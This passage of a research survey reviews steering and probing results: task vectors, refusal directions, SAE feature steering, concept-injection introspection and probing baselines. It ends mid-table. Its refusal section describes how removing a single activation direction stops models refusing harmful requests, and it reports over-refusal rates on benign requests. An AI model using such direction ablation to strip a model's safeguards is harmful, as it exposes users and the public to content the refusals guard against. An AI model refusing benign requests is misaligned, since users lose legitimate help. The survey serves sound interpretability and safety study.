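Da Silva and colleagues used 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, although they left a few out of the task-vector tests for technical reasons. The 11 tasks included opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared the best accuracy at any layer with the accuracy the model achieved when it saw five examples. The table gives the share of combinations that passed each threshold:

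| Method | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, settings tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the original settings, function vectors failed to recover even half of the five-example accuracy in 53% of model–task combinations. Tuning the strength and the number of heads reduced that share to 24%, so poor settings caused many of the failures, but not all. A vector that misses the lowest threshold may still do better than a prompt with no examples. But every figure in the table overstates how well the vectors work, because the best layer was picked after seeing the results.

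The tests also weaken the idea that a few attention heads hold the information about a task. The original work on function vectors found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. On the capital-cities task in Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total. English-to-foreign translation also needed more heads than most other tasks. Task vectors were more dependable in large models, and worked reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters.

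## Does a single direction control refusal?

Steering has carried over from one model to another better for refusal than for any other behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each of 13 chat models that could turn refusals off or on. Other researchers have since found such directions in newer models, and changing them nearly always changes how often the model refuses. However, several directions work in the same model, and different kinds of refusal give directions that overlap but are not identical. These findings contradict the stronger reading of the title, that each model has only one such direction.

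### The original claim

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from five families, with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing this direction from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. In this sense the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

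Both tests measure what the model writes, which makes them stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. But they examine one direction at a time, so they can't show that no other direction would pass. The paper describes itself as closer to an "existence proof" than to a study of the best way to find the direction, and it leaves open what the direction represents. Later work therefore bears on three separate claims:

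- Researchers can find such a direction in other models.
- Changing it changes refusal.
- It is the only direction that does so.

### Newer models

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, repeated the removal test on Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and the model still answered all the benign requests. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that removal cut refusals from 25% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and barely changed its performance on moral judgements, though the low starting rate meant there was less refusal to remove. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computed the direction from a different dataset for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and checked that removing and adding it had the expected effects.

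Removing the direction also affects behaviour other than refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) recomputed the direction for seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Removing it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. The original paper had already reported that removal does little other damage except on this benchmark.

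Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) used the most careful controls in *Which Words a Model Fears*, a study of eight models from four families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They built their direction from words instead of kinds of request, by appending either a harm word, such as "bomb", or a neutral word, such as "garden", to the same prompt and averaging the difference in activations over many prompts and words. Appending an unrelated harm word to a prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

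Subtracting the direction then undid between 41% and 92% of that rise. Adding it to the original prompts, without the harm word, raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same length moved refusal by at most 2 points. In every model, random directions had less effect than the real one even when they were scaled up to disturb the output on benign prompts just as much. This is good evidence for the second claim, although the effect varies a lot in size between models. It also suggests that directions that control refusal can respond to alarming vocabulary as well as to what a request asks for.

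### Effective without being unique

A small example shows how several directions can pass both of the original tests. Suppose a model's activations each consist of two numbers. Harmful requests give (4, 4), harmless requests give (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the two numbers add up to more than 5. The table below lists directions r of length 1. For each, it shows the result of deleting the part of the harmful activation that lies along r, and the result of adding 6r to the harmless activation.

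| Direction r | Harmful, r deleted | Sum | Harmless, 6r added | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 4) | 4 | (6, 0) | 6 |
| (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 | (0, 6) | 6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.16 | (3.6, 4.8) | 8.4 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (3.36, 4.48) | 7.84 | (4.8, −3.6) | 1.2 |

Deleting any of the first three directions stops the refusal, and adding any of them causes one. The same is true of every other direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1), including the difference in means, which points along (1, 1). The fourth direction has neither effect. Each of the first three is therefore "necessary and sufficient" by the original tests, but none is the only direction that passes them.

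Yet this model decides by a single mechanism, comparing one sum with one threshold. As with the orthogonal CCS probes, finding many directions that work doesn't show that a model has many mechanisms.

Wollschläger and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used optimisation to search for cones, sets of directions formed by mixing a few perpendicular ones in any non-negative proportions. For example, the directions between (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a two-dimensional cone. Every model they tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions. But when they compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models. The maximum dimension therefore depends partly on how large an effect a direction must have to count.

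The researchers also tested whether the directions work independently. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in the later layers. The researchers then also required that deleting either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this requirement and still affected refusal much more than random directions did, though each new one tended to work less well than the last. Deleting several together worked better than deleting one, and deleting four or more had a larger effect than deleting the difference-in-means direction.

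Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. A more modest interpretation is that the directions could be separate inputs to one decision. In the two-number model, deleting one number lowers the sum from 8 to 4 and deleting both lowers it to 0, so the effects add up even though both numbers feed the same decision. The researchers also acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. On either interpretation, the original direction is not the only one that works.

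### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions for different kinds ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average similarities of about 0.96 or more.

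Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse most requests, both harmful and benign. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Their main comparison doesn't test that idea well, because at the strengths it used, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 38% to 82% of benign requests depending on the direction, so the directions differ at least in how strongly they act. The choice of direction can also change the wording of a refusal. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as human made Gemma cite its own limitations every time, but the same kind of direction in Llama 3 8B most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

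By contrast, deleting a direction computed from a single kind of refusal never stopped more than 14.1% of Gemma's refusals across the whole test set. A direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. This happens in the two-number model if the threshold is 3 instead of 5. Adding 6 to either number still causes a refusal, but deleting one number leaves a sum of 4, which is still above the threshold.

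A poor estimate of the direction could also explain why deleting it had a weak effect. Joad and colleagues computed two directions from different prompts in the same dataset, and deleting them stopped 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals, respectively. If deleting one direction fails to remove refusals, that is therefore weak evidence that no single direction would remove them.

Joad and colleagues argue for a shared core partly because a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped most refusals. Their main table gives 87.1% for Qwen, 69.5% for Llama and 81.1% for Gemma, but the paper's appendix gives the same figures for directions built in other ways. In the appendix, the better of two mixed versions averaged 35.0%, 37.9% and 45.8% for the three models over five random samples. The mixed direction has a broad effect, but a much smaller one than the main table suggests.

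Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, give better-controlled evidence for a common component. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that a model should refuse because it can't know the answer, one that it should refuse on safety grounds, and an answerable version of each. At the layer where the two refusal directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested. The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction, but this isn't additional evidence. For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the length along the line midway between them is always

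√((1 + c)/2)

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79. The remainder matters too. Probes trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts.

Over-refusal, in which a model declines a safe request because it resembles a harmful one, is a further test. Maskey and colleagues computed a direction for each of several tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and measured how much of each set of directions the best single direction could capture:

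| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

One direction summarises the similar directions behind refusals of harmful requests fairly well in all three models, but this doesn't prove that there is only one. A single line can capture 75% of the squared length of two equally long directions that are 60 degrees apart. The gap between correct and mistaken refusals is large only in Llama, and Maskey and colleagues limit their conclusion about over-refusal accordingly. In Llama, removing the direction for harmful requests lowered correct refusals from 65% to 20% and mistaken ones from 55% to 25%. Removing it is a poor remedy for over-refusal because it reduces correct refusals more than mistaken ones.

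"Refusal direction" may also be the wrong name. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. When a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) suppressed a model's refusal, the model could still represent the request as harmful.

### Why the result carried over

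It isn't known why the refusal result has replicated better than most steering results. One likely reason is that a wide range of directions works, so a rough estimate is good enough. In the two-number model, an estimate could be 45 degrees away from the difference in means and still pass both tests.

The choice of examples probably matters as well. Arditi and colleagues compared requests that normally lead to refusal with requests that don't, which closely matched the behaviour they wanted to change. Raj tested a refusal vector taken from the letters of multiple-choice answers, and adding it did not increase refusals in free text. Refusal is therefore not easy to steer with every vector, though Raj's models, prompts and steering strengths also differed. Harm words also had a consistent effect in one of the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, moving activations the same way along the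 direction in 95% of new combinations of prompt and word. Most other behaviours that researchers steer are less uniform.

A third possibility is that developers train refusal into chat models in similar ways. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in OLMo-3 with the corresponding direction before chat training and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance. This suggests that chat training created most of the refusal direction. But Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others, which found that models refuse some requests even before chat training and that refusal directions from chat models also work on these earlier models. Chat training may therefore strengthen something that already exists.

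If a quick decision just before the reply makes refusal easy to steer, the result may carry over less well to models that reason at length first. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, Reblitz-Richardson found that the written reasoning can change the decision from refusing to complying, or the reverse. This is consistent with the idea but doesn't show that removing or adding a direction would fail in such a model.

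## Do results from closed models reproduce on open ones?

Outsiders can't read or change the activations of closed models, so they have tested two of Anthropic's best-known findings about Claude on open models instead. The first is that features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can steer a model. This works in a small Llama model, though less precisely than the best-known examples suggest. The second is that a model sometimes notices when researchers inject a concept into its activations. One attempt to replicate this on Llama 3.1 405B found nothing, but another team got positive results at an earlier layer of the same model. Open models report that something is unusual more often than they can name the injected concept, and they often confuse an injection with a strange prompt. These results narrow the second claim, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

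### Why a substitute model complicates the test

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that they could not replicate the concept-injection study directly because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the model. Outside tests therefore always use a different model, and usually different software, vectors and scoring.

A positive result on an open substitute shows that the effect isn't peculiar to one company's model, although it can't confirm the rate reported for the original model. A null result is harder to interpret, because the original claim may be wrong, the substitute may lack the ability, or the new tools may have missed it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) state in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that their test assumes different models develop similar features. If that assumption is false, a failure to reproduce the effect in Llama tells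 us little about Claude.

### Steering with SAE features

An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Leaving aside a constant,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction and each f is how active that feature is. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and a large total of f values. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, so the f values total 7. It is also 5 times the third direction, which gives a total of 5, so training favours using the third feature alone. Raising that feature's f from 5 to 15 changes the activation to (9, 12), which is the same as adding a steering vector along the feature's direction. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers have a second language model read passages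 in which the feature is active and write a label for it.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that sparse autoencoder features could steer Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked how to get to a nearby grocery store, the model normally advised walking. When the researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest normal value, the model advised walking across the bridge.

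Ronge and colleagues tried to replicate this on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers, and the basic result held. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about breakfast. Other features made the text sadder, more hypothetical or more like a list.

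Steering worked best in the middle layers. Features in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and those in late layers had little effect. The right strength varied from feature to feature, and more was not always better:

| Feature label | Prompt | Strength | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | 0 | baseball |
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | 1 | soccer |
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | 2 | tennis |
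| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 0 | margarita |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 5 | coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 6 or 8 | hot tea |

Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and show one continuation per setting, so a detour such as the one to soccer may be due to chance. Their steering strengths are also hard to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic set each feature to a multiple of its maximum value, but Ronge and colleagues describe their own method in two ways. The main text of their paper says they added a multiple of the feature's current value, while the table of settings says they added a multiple of its direction. At a strength of 2, an inactive feature would stay at 0 under the first rule and rise to 2 under the second.

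Anthropic researchers reported that they could steer 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 without much loss on a general-knowledge benchmark. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature that did nothing would also pass that test.

Labels also failed to account for context. A feature labelled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. Another, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Labels also did not reliably distinguish similar features. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, and the researchers chose ten terms to match each label. The matching feature responded most strongly to its own terms in only two of the five cases.

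The researchers did not sample features at random, so these examples show that failures are easy to find but not how common they are. Some of the failures may come from using Llama SAEs as substitutes for Anthropic's. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as each Llama SAE. Larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones, so a small one may be more likely to merge exposure to hazards with exposure in photography, as one Llama feature did. The choice of layer may also matter, since the "coff" feature came from layer 29, near the output, whereas Anthropic used a middle layer. But a layer-18 feature labelled as "Morocco" had the same fault, responding to "morsel" and "morals". Testing randomly chosen features from dictionaries of several sizes, all trained on the same layer of Llama, would show how much of the problem is due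 to size.

### Concept injection in Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tested whether models can report on their own activations. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about, and added the vector to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the reply.

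A trial counted as a success only if the reply met four conditions, as judged by another Claude model:

- it said that there was an injected thought
- it named the right concept
- it reported the thought before mentioning the concept
- it was coherent

The third condition excludes cases in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported an injected thought. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then they led to success in only 9 of 100 trials.

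### A null result and a positive one on the same model

An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama 3.1 model, and found no successes in 400 trials. The main experiment used two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, with five strengths and two versions of the prompt. The researcher also found no successes in further sweeps at layers 70, 90 and 100 and at more closely spaced strengths. The replies were coherent at low strengths but named the concept only at high strengths, where they were nonsense.

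If all concepts were equally easy, a 20% success rate would almost certainly produce at least one success in twenty trials at one setting, since the chance of none is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But detection rates vary greatly by concept. Another study found that Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" 0%. If a fifth of concepts always worked and the rest never did, two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64% of the time, however many trials the researcher ran. The two concepts tested on Llama had both worked in Opus, but that doesn't guarantee they would be easy for Llama.

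The choice of layer was probably a bigger problem. The null result came from layers 70 to 100, which the independent researcher had chosen to match the best relative depth in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on the same Llama model and on Qwen3-235B. At layer 30, Llama reported an injected thought in 31.7% of trials and named the right concept in 12.9%, but at layer 70 it reported a thought in only 4.3%. Qwen's detection rate also peaked at layer 30, at 53.9%. Neither model reported an injected thought in the 30 to 50 trials without an injection.

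These rates are not directly comparable with Lindsey's. Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies, which Lindsey counted as failures. If half of the replies were incoherent, a rate of 12.9% among coherent replies would be about 6% of all trials. Lederman and Mahowald's judge also accepted loosely related words as correct.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, reports a further positive replication. Gemma 3 27B detected about 39% of injections at the best setting, with no false positives. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by removing the vector before asking the question. With a plain prompt, an injection raised the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would answer "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model had read a document arguing that such introspection is possible,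 an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

### Noticing an anomaly without identifying it

When Qwen3-235B reported a thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". If the models could identify the injected concept, their mistakes should resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald also tested Qwen with the injection stopped at the end of the prompt. Its detection rate barely changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. They conclude that the model detects a disturbance and then guesses, and that continued steering pushes some guesses towards the right answer.

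Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's internal predictions could often identify the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, though never when it was "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows traces of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

Even the reports of a disturbance may be less specific than they seem. In one setting, Qwen3-235B claimed in 29% of steered trials to feel that it had hands, and at many layers it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At some early layers it reported its own injections much more often than the other model's. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its internal state, but they lost confidence in that reading when longer prompts about the model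 itself also produced few reports.

Singh and colleagues added prompts that pushed a model towards a concept through text, without editing its activations. Four open models often labelled these prompts as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. In Lindsey's design, "something was injected" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so we can't tell from a model's success which of them it is reporting.

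In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a different task, which avoids the problem of a general tendency to say "yes". They injected a vector at one of ten positions, or at none, and read the model's choice from its output probabilities, without a judge.

| Model | Right position, after an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
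| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would give 10% accuracy, and accuracy with random vectors of the same length was below that. The figures are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for average concepts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. It asks the model which of two sentences received the stronger injection, then swaps the strengths. Both tasks can show that a model locates a disturbance, but not that it knows what was injected or distinguishes an injection from other anomalies.

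### Capability, training, vectors or scoring?

A model with only 4 billion parameters can locate an injection, so differences in capability can't explain why some open models detect nothing. Capability may matter more for naming the injected concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's study, but among the other Claude models success didn't closely follow capability.

The evidence is better for post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Macar and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released one from each stage. They also took the version trained only on example replies and trained it further in several ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two replies.

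| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Official, trained on example replies | −11.5 |
| Official, after DPO | +9.8 |
| Further training on preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Further training with DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |

Training can also suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B, at a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The independent researcher suspected that the result on Llama was null because Llama lacked something in Anthropic's post-training. Lederman and Mahowald's results show that detection doesn't require Anthropic's training, but that training could still help Claude meet all four conditions at once.

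The quality of the vectors and the injection could explain much of the rest. The null result came from a compressed, 8-bit version of Llama and different software from Lindsey's. The prompt also matters, and its effect differs between models. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reduced accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%. Singh and colleagues could not reproduce detection in Qwen2.5-72B, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found 55% accuracy without a document (chance is 50%) and at least 79% with any of five documents.

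Outside researchers could settle part of the disagreement by running Llama 3.1 405B at layers 20 to 100 with all 50 of Lindsey's original words, in both 8-bit and full precision, and scoring every reply under both sets of rules. This would separate the effects of layer, compression and scoring. To separate capability from post-training, they could give base models of several sizes the same post-training, and give one base model several kinds of post-training. Each test should include a model known to detect injections, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did with one trained for the purpose. If a set-up finds nothing even in that model, its null results for other models are weak evidence that they can't detect injections.

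Only Anthropic can run the remaining comparison, which would apply Lindsey's original code to Llama 3.1 405B and the misleading prompts and ten-position task to Claude. If the original code succeeded on Llama where the independent attempt had failed, differences in tools would probably explain the earlier failure. If Claude also reported injections in response to the misleading prompts, the original 20% result would be better evidence of anomaly detection than of introspection.

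## What remains when the baselines are stronger?

The dispute over concept injection is partly about what else could make a model answer "yes". A similar concern applies to other probing and steering results, because a high score is informative only if something simpler can't match it. Many reported effects are smaller when measured against stronger baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that sentiment probes did no better on a trained model than on copies of it with random weights. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting steered models better on average than any of the methods that edit activations, and that difference in means beat SAE features. Newer steering methods have since overtaken prompting on part of that benchmark, but probes built on SAE features still rarely beat ordinary ones. Prompting is the right baseline for controlling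 a model's text, but not for learning what a direction does.

### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common class | One answer is much more common than the other |
| A classifier that sees only the words | The text gives the answer away |
| The same probe trained on random labels | The probe can memorise almost any labelling |
| The same probe on a network with random weights | The information was already in the input |
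| Random steering vectors of equal length | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |
| A plain prompt | Asking the model works just as well |

Always guessing the most common class can give high accuracy but not a high AUROC. If 90% of statements are false, a probe that always answers "false" is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every statement the same score.

A text-only classifier uses the text but not the model's activations. The simplest kind, a bag of words, fits a logistic regression to the number of times each word occurs. If a text-only classifier does as well as the probe, the test can't show that the activations contain anything more than the words do. A keyword check came close to solving one setting of a lie-detection benchmark.

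### Random labels

A probe can also score well because it is flexible enough to learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. A control task assigns each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

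Suppose a probe has to decide whether each of 1,000 test words is a noun, and half of them are. It gets 900 right, 40 percentage points better than guessing. The researcher then labels each distinct word by coin flip and trains a control probe of the same kind on those labels. The control probe has memorised the labels of the 700 test words that also occur in the training data, but it can only guess at the other 300.

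| Labels | 700 familiar words | 300 new words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 700 right | 150 right | 85% |
| Real | 660 right | 240 right | 90% |

The margin has shrunk from 40 points to 5, so the 90% figure is weak evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. A probe with this much capacity could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorising which words are usually nouns, though the small margin doesn't prove that it did. On the new words, where memorising can't help, the real probe was right 80% of the time and the control probe 50%. Testing on new words is a more direct check for memorisation than comparing totals.

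Hewitt and Liang ran this comparison on ELMo, an early language model that is not a transformer, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do almost equally well on the real task, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. The control task shows that the large hidden layer mostly added capacity to memorise. Linear probes can also memorise, since this one learned 71% of an arbitrary labelling.

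Control tasks are a stricter baseline than shuffled labels, which Azaria and Mitchell used to test their truth classifier. Shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples, so a probe trained on them should do no better than chance on test data, however much it memorises. In a control task, the labels a probe memorises still apply to the test set.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task looks nothing like natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so it also depends on how easily a probe can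 recognise individual words from the activations. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare probes on the same activations.

A control can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. A probe could do well just by identifying the position and predicting its usual success rate. The control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

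### Networks with random weights

In 2009, brain researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some small regions of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, testing 1,000 regions with no signal would produce about 50 false discoveries.

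Searches through thousands of SAE features carry the same risk. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to sentiment among the 512 most active ones in a layer of Pythia-70M. A method designed to keep false discoveries to about 10% selected 129 of them. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also go unselected because its signal is weak or another feature duplicates it.

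*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that language models have a harder version of the problem, which a correction for multiple tests doesn't fix. A probe can do much better than chance on a network that has learned nothing. The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B copies of the network with random weights and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

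With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If five of the copies match the trained network, p is 6/101, or about 0.06, and the result is not significant at the usual threshold.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks. Probes that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an early Google model, beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the 100 random copies, although the later layers came closer to a significant difference. For parts of speech, also with BERT, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always choosing the most common tag.

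The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors each token starts with, and had random weights only in the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. A probe after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was about 25 standard deviations. This result still supports the claim that the model's layers add geographical information, but most of the information the probe could recover was already in the embeddings.

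A trained network can contain information about a property even if a random network matches its score, as the paper itself points out for parts of speech. Much of that information is in the words, and random layers pass it on, so the comparison measures what training added. Even for that purpose, accuracy can mislead. In Hewitt and Liang's results, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network could rely more on recognising individual words, so the nearly equal scores may have had different sources and don't establish that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

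Truth probes have done better on this kind of test than the sentiment probes. Bao and colleagues' probes, for example, fell almost to chance on a copy of the model with random weights. Sentiment is easy to pick up from single words such as "awful", but no single word makes "Tokyo is in Poland" false.

### Random vectors of equal length

For steering, the closest equivalent of a random network is a random vector. Adding any long vector disturbs a model and may make it refuse less or change its answers, regardless of what the vector represents. Steering with a random vector of the same length tests whether length explains the effect.

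A random vector is a fairly easy control to beat. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so a random vector of length 10 moves an activation only about 0.16 along any particular direction. If a steering vector beats this control, the direction matters, but the vector might still work through something related to the target, such as the letter B instead of the behaviour it labels. Vectors built from the same examples with the answers randomly swapped are a stricter control, because they come from the same kind of activations as the steering vector.

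Vectors of equal length may disturb a model by different amounts, since it may be much more sensitive to some directions than others. Raj and Zhang and colleagues therefore matched their random vectors to the real ones by disturbance as well as length. A single random vector is also not enough, since Al Zami and colleagues had to draw many random directions to find the few that nearly matched their lie probe.

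### AxBench

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors can show that it has an effect, but not that it is worth using. *AxBench* compares steering with the obvious alternatives. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of public SAE features. GPT-4o mini wrote replies that included each concept, and the researchers combined these with ordinary replies to make 144 training examples per concept.

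The benchmark has two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to recognise whether a passage contains the concept. The test includes hard cases in which a related word appears in a different sense. In steering, the model answers ordinary requests while the method tries to bring in the concept. A language model then rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the request (r) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

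score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five requests and tested it on five others. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
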